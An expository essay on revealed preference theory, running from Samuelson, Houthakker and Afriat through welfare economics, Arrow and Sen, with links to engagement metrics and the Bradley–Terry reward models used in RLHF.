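# How revealed preference assumptions traveled from economics into engagement metrics and reward models

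## The inference from what people choose to what is good for them

Revealed preference is the idea that what people choose shows what they prefer. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 as a new basis for the theory of consumer demand, because economists can record purchases but cannot measure satisfaction. Later economists used choices to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Web companies rank videos and posts by what users click and watch, and AI developers train chatbots on records of which answers people picked. These practices rest on a similar inference from what people choose to what is good for them, but their historical connection to Samuelson's idea differs from one practice to the next.

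Grocers, video companies and chatbot developers can all infer people's preferences from their actions and change what they offer in response. When a shopper buys rye bread from a shelf that also holds white, the grocer infers that the shopper prefers rye and orders more. When a viewer watches a ten-minute clip to the end, the video company infers that the viewer liked it and moves similar clips to the top of the page. When a worker paid to compare chatbot answers marks one of two replies to the same question as better, the developer infers that people prefer replies of that sort and adjusts the chatbot to write more of them.

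How strong the evidence is from each act depends on the circumstances. The shopper spent money and could see both loaves. The viewer spent ten minutes, and the company has no record of what else they might have done with that time, such as sleeping. The rater gave up nothing by marking the left reply rather than the right one, and will probably never use either.

### Preferences, utilities and scores

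The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "this person prefers X to Y". Liking rye bread counts as a preference only when it means liking rye more than something else, such as white bread. A utility function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for preferred options. This is possible only if the person's preferences are complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers rye to white and white to crackers also prefers rye to crackers).

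Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers has meaning. In the bread example, 100, 2 and 1 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. With cardinal utility, the gaps between the numbers also have meaning. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to measure these gaps from choices between gambles. If the shopper prefers white bread for certain to a coin toss between rye and crackers, white bread must be more than halfway up the scale from crackers to rye.

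A revealed preference is inferred from what a person chooses, while a stated preference is one the person reports when asked, as in a survey or a rating. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) sets out the weakness of each. Inference from choices works cleanly only for people with unlimited time and knowledge, while people who are asked for their preferences may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording. A rater's pick is hard to classify. It is a stated preference because somebody asked for it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an answer can be read either as a report on the speaker's own mind or as behaviour. Developers who train chatbots on ratings mostly treat them as behaviour.

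An engagement metric is a number that summarises how much people use a product, such as clicks, time spent or days active. A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, learns to write by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. A reward model is another model, trained on human judgments, that scores text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model to produce text that scores higher. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) deliberately chose the name "reward model" over "preference model" because developers use the score as a training target, and it need not accurately reflect anyone's values.

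Reward scores do more than rank answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. The model predicts near-unanimity when the gap is wide and a split when it is narrow. Raters who only mark one of two answers as better do not report the size of the gap, so developers estimate it by applying the formula to how often raters choose each answer. Some developers also ask for scores from 1 to 5, but Lambert and colleagues note that developers often reduce these to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

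### Five assumptions between an act and a person's good

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) observes that philosophers and welfare economists frequently assume that people's choices reveal their preferences, and often also hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. These claims are separate, and using choices to measure value usually requires three more.

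The choice assumption is that choosing A when B was available shows that the person prefers A to B. In the Encyclopedia's counterexample, a host offers a dinner guest, Erna, the last apple in the fruit basket, and she declines out of politeness. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who sees only her refusal would wrongly conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple. She was choosing between being polite and being greedy, which a record of the fruit she ate would not show.

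Some economists avoid the difficulty by defining a preference as a pattern in choices, with no claim about what goes on in anyone's head, so that the choice assumption cannot be false. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman reply that preferences are states of mind, whereas choices are actions that also depend on what people believe. Under the economists' definition, a statement such as "Erna prefers nothing to an apple" only redescribes what she did, so it gives no reason to think that she is better off without the apple.

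Under the stability assumption, a preference exists before the choice and does not depend on timing, presentation or the system measuring it. But an office worker who drinks black coffee for a month because the kitchen has run out of milk may end the month preferring it black. Franklin and colleagues argue that online platforms routinely change preferences in this way, because a recommender system learns from what users did and shows them more of it, which alters what they like. Psychologists have gone further, arguing that people often construct a preference when asked for it, influenced by how the question is framed. Lambert and colleagues note a similar problem with raters, whose preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, whereas developers treat each label as independent of the last.

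Real people also choose inconsistently, and the noise assumption treats these inconsistencies as random error around one true preference. Sometimes they are, as when a tired shopper grabs the wrong loaf. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes training simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of short video clips, and its method assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. But inconsistency can also have a pattern. A buyer might compare three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the others are as good, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue, and would make the same choices again tomorrow. More observations would average out random error but not this cycle, and no set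 of scores for the three boxes can reproduce it.

An observer also cannot tell from the choices alone which departures are errors. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that, without some normative assumption, observation cannot reveal both what a person prefers and how rational the person is. If a viewer keeps watching until two in the morning, the viewing log is the same whether they love the programme or are failing to stop.

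The welfare assumption is that people are better off when they get what they prefer. It fails when people are misinformed, as when someone with a nut allergy buys a cake without knowing that it contains almonds. It also fails, less obviously, for preferences that are not about the person's own life. A woman who gives a month's wages to famine relief gets what she prefers, but it would be odd to conclude that she gains more well-being than the wages would have given her. Amartya Sen pressed this point in 1977. The Encyclopedia concludes from it that preference cannot be tied tightly to both choice and welfare. Preference has to include duty, habit and concern for others to explain everything people choose, but it has to leave out much of that to track well-being. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* accordingly argues that welfare economists have been using the word in two senses, and that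 the deadlock in their field comes from confusing them.

A common way to repair this inference is to count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. This handles the almond cake example well enough, but it loses most of the original appeal of revealed preference, because nobody can observe what an ideally informed shopper would choose.

The aggregation assumption is that many people's choices can be combined into one score that stands for all of them. This can fail even with three friends planning a holiday. Ana ranks the beach first, then the mountains, then the city. Ben ranks mountains, city, beach. Carla ranks city, beach, mountains. Two of the three prefer the beach to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the beach. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Any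 single ranking must therefore overrule a majority on at least one comparison, and whoever computes the ranking decides which one. Lambert and colleagues make a related complaint about reward models. In the studies they reviewed, people and reward models agreed on roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons, and such low agreement may hide groups of raters who want different things.

How many of the assumptions matter depends on what the observer wants to do. A grocer restocking shelves needs only weak versions of the first two, enough to predict that rye will sell next week, and does not need to know whether rye is good for anyone. A company that treats longer viewing as proof that its product has improved people's lives needs all five. The developer with the paid rater needs a further assumption, because the rater is not the person who will read the answer. Raters generally work from detailed instructions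 about which styles and values to favour, so a pick may reflect the instructions, the rater's own taste, or a guess about what some future user would like.

### Telling a borrowed idea from a reinvented one

When the same assumption appears in economics and in software engineering, the engineers sometimes, but not always, got it from the economists. Four kinds of evidence can help show whether they did: a citation, a person who moved between the fields, a formula taken from economics, and a repeated argument.

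The best evidence of influence is a citation by the people who built the system. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their formula follows the Bradley–Terry model and is a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule. This documents a debt to statistics and mathematical psychology, but does not by itself establish a debt to Samuelson. Franklin and colleagues describe recommender systems as a form of revealed preference and cite Samuelson's 1938 paper, but they were commenting in 2022 on systems that others had built. Their citation shows that the comparison is apt, but it is not evidence that the builders had read any economics.

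Economists who joined technology companies could have brought revealed preference assumptions with them, but their moves alone don't show that they did. Hal Varian had worked on revealed preference before he joined Google in May 2002. The publication list *Hal Varian* at IDEAS/RePEc, an economics database, includes his 1991 paper on testing data for consistency with it. He became Google's chief economist and, while there, published a survey of the subject, *Revealed Preference* (2006). The European Central Bank's biography *Hal R. Varian* describes his Google work as auction design, econometrics, finance, corporate strategy and public policy, and does not mention engagement metrics. *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* (Athey and Luca, 2019) describes a larger migration, in which technology companies hired hundreds of economists with doctorates within five years. Susan Athey was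 part of it, having served as chief economist at Microsoft, as *Tech* (Smith, 2019), an interview with her and Luca, mentions. To show that any of these economists brought a particular assumption along, one would need a document in which they apply it.

Two fields can arrive at the Bradley-Terry model independently, so finding it in both is weak evidence that one followed the other, unless the notation or references also match. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty separate derivations of the equation, with starting points ranging from axioms about rational choice to the rules of sudden-death play-offs. One statistician derived it in 1988 by maximising entropy, apparently unaware that another had done the same two years earlier.

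Finding the same argument in both fields is even weaker evidence that one influenced the other, because common sense can lead people to it independently. Economists distrusted what people say about themselves and looked at what they do. Designers of recommender systems largely dropped users' ratings in favour of behaviour because, Franklin and colleagues report, ratings predicted future behaviour less well than past behaviour did. The conclusions are similar, but the designers' reason is practical and needs no theory of preference. It also favours behaviour from the outset, since the test for each kind of data is how well it predicts behaviour.

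Two fields can also reach the same idea independently. Signs of this include different starting points, different purposes and a long period without mutual citation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two fields that differed in both starting point and purpose. Economists estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices to predict the effects of policies, such as a change in Denmark's car tax. Computer scientists infer a goal from demonstrations to train a machine to pursue it. The economists attributed erratic behaviour to factors the observer cannot see, while the computer scientists reached nearly the same equations from a principle about assuming as little as possible. Rawat and Rust conclude that the origins were independent. Their verdict deserves some weight because John Rust helped to create the economic branch and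 would have had reason to claim priority for it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also calls revealed preference theory similar in spirit to the computer scientists' method, and adds that revealed preference analysis had made little use of that method.

Missing citations do not prove that engineers developed an idea independently of economics. An engineer may have learned it in an undergraduate economics course and never thought to credit it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026), economists mainly want to understand behaviour and worry about whether their data can identify its causes, while reinforcement learning researchers want a system that acts well and worry about whether they can compute it.

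Someone who reinvents a method instead of borrowing it from a literature is less likely to come across the objections to it. They need the same assumptions to make the mathematics work, but may not know that economists and philosophers spent decades arguing over them.

The history includes both independent rediscovery and direct borrowing, and the Bradley–Terry model is an example of each. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 without knowing of his work. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry and used the model to turn human comparisons into rewards for a machine.

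## Samuelson's theory: recovering preferences from purchases

Samuelson introduced revealed preference while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. At the time, economists explained demand (how much of each good people buy at given prices and incomes) by assuming that people buy whatever gives them the most utility, but nobody could observe utility.

*Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) sets out the standard history of the problem. In the late nineteenth century, British economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth treated utility as an amount of pleasure. Edgeworth wished for an instrument to measure it, but most scholars then accepted introspection as a form of observation. By the early twentieth century they no longer did, and the pleasure theory lost its support. Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks and Roy Allen, responded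 by giving up amounts of utility and keeping only the order in which a consumer ranks bundles. A bundle is a list of quantities, such as two loaves and four cartons of milk. They described tastes with indifference curves, each of which joins bundles that a consumer likes equally well.

Samuelson argued in 1938 that the objection to utility also applied to indifference curves. The slope of a curve is the amount of milk a person would give up for one more loaf of bread without feeling worse off, and nobody can observe that either. Economists explained demand by assuming that the slope changes in a particular way as people get more bread, but they had chosen this assumption largely because it led to plausible demand. He complained that even the newest work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

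In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) mocked the older theory for the same circularity. Austrian economists insisted that people maximise utility. When asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it gave them the most satisfaction, so without the word "utility" their claim was only that people do what they do.

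### The weak axiom

According to the lecture, Samuelson found the way out while arguing with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler. Haberler objected to his assumption that indifference curves are convex, which roughly means that people prefer a mixture of goods to a lot of one. Samuelson retorted that if the curves bent the other way, the index numbers in Haberler's doctoral thesis were no good. Those index numbers compare what people consumed in two periods by valuing both sets of purchases at the same prices. On reflection, Samuelson saw that the same calculation could refute the claim that a consumer is maximising anything, with only two purchases.

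Suppose a shopper buys one bundle when another would have cost no more. By the choice assumption, the shopper prefers the bundle they bought, and economists call it "revealed preferred" to the other. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is that two different bundles are never each revealed preferred to the other. In symbols, let p₁ be the prices in week 1 and x₁ the bundle bought, and let p₁·x₂ be what week 2's bundle would have cost at week 1's prices. Then, for two different bundles:

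if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂.

If the shopper could have afforded week 2's bundle in week 1 but did not buy it, then week 1's bundle must have been too expensive in week 2.

A shopper could break the rule in two weeks. In week 1, a loaf costs 1 and a carton of milk costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 loaves and 4 cartons for 10. In week 2, a loaf costs 2 and a carton costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 loaves and 2 cartons, also for 10. In each week, the other week's bundle would have cost 8 (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 in week 1, and 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 in week 2). So each bundle is revealed preferred to the other. In either week, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left for more food, so no consistent ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

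Index numbers for this shopper contradict each other, as Samuelson's retort implied. The value of the shopper's consumption fell by a fifth between the weeks at week 1's prices, from 10 to 8, but rose by a quarter at week 2's prices, from 8 to 10.

A violation does not show what caused it. The shopper may have misread the price labels, or had guests in week 2 who ate a lot of toast. To conclude that the shopper chose inconsistently, an economist must make the stability assumption that the shopper's tastes were the same in both weeks.

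### Houthakker and longer chains of choices

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time. This is enough to rule out cycles when there are only two goods, but with three or more, a shopper can satisfy the axiom and still choose bundle A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose that bread, milk and eggs cost 1, 2 and 3 in week 1, then 3, 1 and 2 in week 2, then 2, 3 and 1 in week 3. The shopper spends 8 each week, buying two units each of bread and eggs in week 1, bread and milk in week 2, and milk and eggs in week 3.

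| Cost at the prices of | Bread and eggs (bought in week 1) | Bread and milk (bought in week 2) | Milk and eggs (bought in week 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Week 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Week 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the shopper bought bread and eggs when bread and milk would have cost only 6, so bread and eggs is revealed preferred to bread and milk. In the same way, bread and milk is revealed preferred to milk and eggs, and milk and eggs to bread and eggs. The weak axiom holds because no two bundles are revealed preferred to each other, but the three preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can fit them all.

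Samuelson had suspected that ruling out such circles would close the gap. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and others persuaded him to leave the conjecture out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His strong axiom is that no chain of revealed preferences, however long, leads back to its starting point.

It was already obvious that anyone maximising a well-behaved utility function would obey the strong axiom. As the economist Alan Isaac explains in lecture notes from 2008, Houthakker proved the reverse, that if a consumer's demand obeys the axiom, some utility function would generate exactly that demand. In 1960 David Gale showed that the weak axiom does not imply the strong one by constructing a pattern of demand that satisfied only the weak one.

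In 1959, Kenneth Arrow applied the weak axiom to choices from any set of options, with or without prices. In this setting, it implies the strong axiom. If the same shopper were offered all three bundles from the table as gifts, taking bread and eggs would contradict their choice in week 3, when they bought milk and eggs even though bread and eggs would have cost less. Taking either of the other bundles would lead to a similar contradiction.

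Amartya Sen later showed that the weak axiom only needs to hold for every set of two or three options for this to work. He also asked whether the extension was justified. If the axiom is a requirement of rationality, the extension seems natural, since there is no obvious reason why rationality should apply only to shopping. But if the axiom is a hypothesis about how people behave, it might hold in shops and fail elsewhere, and Sen noted that economists seldom tested it in either setting.

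### Fitting a utility function to real purchases

Samuelson and Houthakker had worked with complete demand functions, which specify what a person would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. No real record contains that much. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967), Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases.

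Afriat's condition, now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, relaxes the strong axiom to allow ties. A shopper who likes two equally priced bundles equally well might buy one this week and the other next week. These choices violate the strong axiom but not the generalised one. The generalised axiom requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, the shopper never bought B when A was strictly cheaper.

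*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the modern form of Afriat's theorem. A list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when it fits some utility function under which a small change to the bundle could always make the shopper better off. Without this condition, any list would fit, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles maximises utility whatever they buy.

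The theorem also supplies a way to find the function. For each week t, one looks for a number uₜ to stand for the utility of that week's bundle, and a positive number λₜ to stand for the utility of a little extra money. For every pair of weeks s and t, these must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

The bracket is how much more week s's bundle would have cost in week t than the bundle the shopper bought that week. If week s's bundle would have been cheaper, the bracket is negative, so that bundle must get a lower utility than the one the shopper bought. The bread and milk purchases that broke the weak axiom give u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

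Now suppose the shopper faces the same two sets of prices but buys 6 loaves and 2 cartons in week 1, and 2 loaves and 6 cartons in week 2. Each bundle costs 10 when bought and 14 at the other week's prices. One solution sets both utilities to 10 and both values of λ to 1. Afriat's method then gives any bundle of b loaves and m cartons a utility equal to the smaller of b + 2m and 2b + m. In week 1, a bundle costs b + 2m, so no bundle the shopper can buy with 10 has a utility above 10, and the one they bought has a utility of exactly 10. The same reasoning works for week 2.

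This function makes the two bundles equally good. But the inequalities also hold if u₁ is 12 and u₂ is 10, which makes the shopper better off in week 1, or if u₁ is 10 and u₂ is 12, which makes the shopper better off in week 2. All three functions fit the purchases. We can't tell from the purchases which function is right, because in each week the shopper could not afford the other week's bundle.

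A perfect fit also shows little about how the shopper decided. Suppose a household puts half its weekly money in a jar for bread and half in a jar for milk, then spends whatever is in each jar. Its purchases will never violate the axioms, because maximising a standard utility function, the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, would produce the same behaviour. Yet nobody in the household has compared two bundles. Samuelson made a similar point about physics in his Nobel lecture. A physicist may find it useful to describe a falling apple as minimising a certain quantity without concluding that the apple has a purpose.

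Some features of a utility function cannot be tested with this kind of data. Afriat's theorem implies that if any utility function of the required kind fits a list of purchases made at ordinary fixed prices, a concave one fits too. Concave utility functions have convex indifference curves, so a record of such purchases could not have settled Samuelson's argument with Haberler about whether the curves are convex.

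In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), Varian turned Afriat's theorem into a practical tool, two decades before he joined Google. He showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover preferences from them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. The usual alternative was to choose a formula and estimate its parameters, but Isaac points out that this can make it impossible to test for consistency. Demand estimated using the Cobb-Douglas formula with the usual restrictions will be consistent with utility maximisation whatever the shopper did.

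If Varian's test is applied strictly, a consumer who violates the theory even once fails it. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, therefore proposed an index of how badly a consumer violates the theory. Economists often express the size of a violation as wasted money. In the original bread and milk example, the shopper spent 10 in week 1 although 8 would have bought a bundle that their week 2 purchase revealed to be preferred, so they wasted 20% of their spending. Varian calculated his index for 38 consumers and found their behaviour very close to optimising. But disregarding small violations requires some version of the noise assumption.

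### What the programme was for

In 1938 Samuelson wanted to build demand theory without utility, but by 1950 economists were using revealed preference for almost the opposite purpose. According to Isaac, Samuelson accepted in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) that revealed preference and utility theory could complement each other. Houthakker then proved that demand satisfying the strong axiom can always be traced back to a utility function. Later work mostly emphasised this equivalence, and economists came to use revealed preference to recover utility functions.

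Samuelson defended his approach as operationalist, meaning that it followed the doctrine that a scientific concept is meaningful only if one can state how to measure it. Length qualifies because one can describe how to lay down a ruler. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, argues that revealed preference and its weak and strong axioms do not meet this standard, whatever their mathematical implications, and that Samuelson was theorising from first principles. For example, the complete demand function includes what a person would buy at prices they will never face, which no one can observe. Cohen suggests that Samuelson may have expected his theory and his method to converge eventually. Afriat's theorem brought them closer by replacing the demand function with a list of actual purchases.

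Wong makes a broader criticism in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, first published in 1978, disputing that the programme was ever completed and that Samuelson's contributions to it are consistent with one another. The aims of 1938 and 1950 conflict. If utility is objectionable because nobody can observe it, then proving that a new theory is equivalent to utility theory is awkward, because the two theories make the same predictions about purchases and no purchase could be evidence for one over the other. If the aim is to measure utility, however, the equivalence is what one would want.

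Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, offers a possible answer to part of this charge. He argues that revealed preference is a broad framework containing several theories, which share some features and differ sharply on others. On this view, a theory that does without utility and a theory that recovers it can both be legitimate, and the mistake is to treat them as one. Hands treats what Samuelson himself intended as a separate question.

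Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, doubts that Samuelson changed his mind about utility between 1938 and 1950. After reviewing Samuelson's work as a doctoral student, he concludes that Samuelson tried out conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937 and had become an advocate of ordinal utility by about the middle of 1938. If Moscati is right, the February 1938 paper attacking the "vestigial traces" of utility records a position that Samuelson held only briefly. Samuelson supported this view in 1970, when he recalled that from the beginning he had wanted to know what testable predictions follow if consumers maximise ordinal utility. But that memory was more than thirty years old, and it fits poorly with the opening of the 1938 paper.

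According to a third account, in Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal in 1938 was to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left them better off. The idea's origin in index numbers gives this some support, since economists use them to compare living standards. But Samuelson opens the paper by complaining that explanations of demand were circular, and he doesn't mention making anyone better off there. Treating purchases as evidence of well-being also requires the welfare assumption, which isn't in any of the three axioms.

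### What the theory needs from the data

The mathematical results apply to a particular kind of record, an individual's purchases at known prices. Most later uses of revealed preference lack at least one of these conditions:

- Prices that vary. An economist learns about tastes by watching the same person respond to different prices. If someone's spending grows much faster than prices change, each year's bundle would have been unaffordable the year before, so no violation can appear and the test shows nothing. A free video has no money price at all.
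- A budget that the person spends in full. The budget separates what the shopper turned down from what they could not afford. A viewer has a budget of time, but the video company does not know how large it is.
- Known alternatives. Prices and a budget together define every bundle that the shopper could have bought. A video company knows which clips it displayed, but not which ones the viewer noticed. Raters comparing two chatbot answers meet this condition better than shoppers do, because they see exactly two options.
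- Repeated choices by one person. The axioms concern the consistency of a single chooser. If a developer pools comparisons from many raters, a cycle may mean only that the raters disagree with one another. Even with one person, an economist may need a very large number of observations to detect a violation of the strong axiom when the weak axiom holds.

The theory also needs the stability assumption, which can fail even with groceries. Isaac describes a problem that the economist Robert Pollak raised about habits. If eating something today makes a person like it more tomorrow, a far-sighted consumer will plan a lifetime of purchases together. Those purchases then amount to one choice from one lifetime budget, so there is no other choice to check it against for consistency.

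## How welfare economics came to treat choice as a measure of well-being

Suppose a mother buys her son a full dinner every night and eats whatever he leaves. Her purchases could satisfy the axioms of revealed preference, and an economist could fit a utility function to them. The function would rank the weeks by how well the son ate and would not show whether the mother was hungry. The economist can treat it as a measure of her welfare only by adding the welfare assumption, that she is better off when she gets what she prefers.

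Economists usually give two reasons for treating choice as a measure of well-being. People tend to know more about their own lives than any official does, and many economists also think that a person's own view of their interests should prevail even when it is mistaken. Thoma (2020), in an essay on the economist Robert Sugden, calls the second idea the anti-paternalist ideal and points out that it does not specify which of a person's attitudes make up their interests. To identify those interests, orthodox welfare economists derive preferences from observed choices and assume that they are consistent, stable and independent of context. The related doctrine of consumer sovereignty, a name that William Hutt popularised in the 1930s, holds that consumers' choices should decide what an economy produces.

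### Robbins and the comparison of people's utilities

Earlier welfare economists relied less on choice. Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou followed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in judging a policy by the total utility of everyone it affected. Moving a pound from a rich man to a poor woman would normally raise the total, because she needs it more. This reasoning depends on comparing what the pound is worth to each of them.

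Lionel Robbins attacked comparisons of different people's well-being in the 1930s. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in 1938, echoing Jevons. He recalled reading about a Brahmin who, when told of Bentham's system, objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but he could think of no observation that would refute the claim. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness in practice, so long as economists did not present this as a scientific finding.

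Choices also cannot show whether a policy raises total utility, because they do not fix the scale of anyone's utility. Suppose a new tax raises one person's utility from 3 to 5 and lowers another's from 8 to 7, so the total rises by 1. If an economist multiplies all of the second person's utilities by ten, the new numbers fit that person's choices exactly as well. But the second person's loss is now 10, so the total falls by 8.

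Sen's 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, describes how economists then gave up comparing different people's well-being altogether. This left them with roughly the information on a ballot paper, which shows how each person ranks the options but not how much is at stake for anyone.

### From the Pareto criterion to the compensation test

By the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The only choice data it requires is each person's ranking of the options. Applying it also requires assuming that people are better off with the options they rank higher, and accepting the mild value judgment that it is good to help one person without harming anyone else.

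Nearly every real policy harms somebody, so economists can rarely use the Pareto criterion to judge one. The criterion also ignores how much each person has. Economists have proved that competitive markets, under demanding conditions, leave no Pareto improvements to make. But Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, notes that someone who enters such a market with very little may leave it still poor, and would then have reason not to be impressed by the theorem. Without the assumption that choice measures well-being, the theorem shows only that no rearrangement could move someone up their own preference ranking without moving someone else down theirs.

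In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge policies that make some people worse off. A change passes their test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain. Repeal lowered the price of bread but also reduced landlords' incomes. It passed the test if bread buyers gained enough to compensate the landlords, even if the landlords received nothing. Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether landlords should be compensated.

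The test needs more information from people's choices than the Pareto criterion does, because it depends on how much they would pay for a gain or accept for a loss. It also adds a much stronger value judgment, that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If the winners do pay, nobody loses and the change already meets the Pareto criterion. If they don't, calling the change an improvement means weighing one person's loss against another's gain, which is the comparison Robbins had ruled out.

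In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the compensation test. A policy alters incomes and prices, which affects what people can afford to pay one another. So a policy can pass the test and, once it is in place, reversing it can pass too.

### Consumer surplus and a bus route

Economists usually apply the compensation test by adding up consumer surplus, which is the most that people would have paid for something minus what they did pay. The French engineer Jules Dupuit used the idea in 1844 to value public works, and Marshall later made it standard. Economists infer the most people would have paid from how much they buy at different prices. If a shopper buys one loaf when the price is 5 and a second only when it falls to 3, the loaves are worth 5 and 3 to them. At a price of 3 they buy both and have a surplus of 2.

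Surplus gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a town can run a new evening bus down one of two streets. The first street has one resident, who has 2,000 a week to spend, and the second has nine, who each have 200 a week. A weekly pass costs 2, and each resident would pay at most 5% of their weekly money for the bus.

| | Residents | Most each would pay | Surplus each | Total surplus |
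|---|---|---|---|---|
| First street | 1 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Second street | 9 | 10 | 8 | 72 |

By this calculation, the bus goes to the one rich resident. This allocation also passes the compensation test, since the rich resident could pay the other nine residents 8 a week each and still be 26 ahead. If the nine had 2,000 a week each and would still give up 5% of it for the bus, the surplus on their street would be 882, even though neither the bus nor their wish to ride it had changed.

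The rich resident is willing to pay ten times as much for the bus as a neighbour, but may not want it ten times as much. Adding these amounts together assumes that a unit of money is equally valuable to everyone, which people's purchases cannot show. Arnold Harberger stated this assumption openly in 1971, when he proposed that economists should normally add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them.

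Hicks defended the compensation test by arguing that, over a long run of such decisions, almost everyone would probably end up better off. That is plausible if different people gain each time. But if planners use surplus to choose every bus route, the same street may benefit each time.

### A welfare function and Arrow's theorem

Abram Bergson in 1938 and Samuelson in 1947 put the value judgments into the formula itself. In its usual form, their social welfare function is

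W = F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where each u is one person's utility and F specifies how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. One version of F adds up the utilities, and another looks only at whoever is worst off. An F that gave enough extra weight to the residents with 200 a week would send the bus down the second street. Choice data supply each person's ranking of the options, but F has to come from ethics, as Samuelson acknowledged. This makes the function more candid than a surplus calculation, but less useful to an official who wants an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's ethics.

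Arrow asked in 1951 whether a reasonable rule could derive society's ranking from individual rankings alone. He wanted the rule to work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete and transitive result. The rule should rank one option above another if everybody does, and its ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's preferences should always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are at least three options. The three friends in the earlier holiday example show how majority voting fails.

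Samuelson maintained that the theorem did not affect his function, which starts from the preferences people actually have and need not work for every set they might have had. Sen thought the impossibility arises because the rules have too little information. Measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not help unless they can be compared between people, but even rough comparisons, such as who is worse off than whom, are enough to avoid the impossibility.

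In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans lost, even though we can't put an exact number on anyone's feelings. That confidence does not come from choice data, since nobody has ever had to choose between being Nero and being another Roman.

### Sen on duty and the chooser's aims

Sen also argued, over two decades, that choice can be a poor guide to welfare even for a single person, where the problem of comparing people doesn't arise.

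Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that people's choices may not reveal their preferences. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet. Suppose both keep quiet because they follow a code against informing. An observer who infers preferences from actions will conclude that each prefers silence, although each would rather have been the only one to confess. Both are also better off, by their real preferences, than if they had both acted on those preferences.

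In *Rational Fools*, Sen objected to what he called definitional egoism. Economists define a person's preference as whatever the person chooses, and utility as a number that represents the preference. By definition, then, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. Sen argued that this approach presumes too little, because choices are not the only evidence about welfare, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

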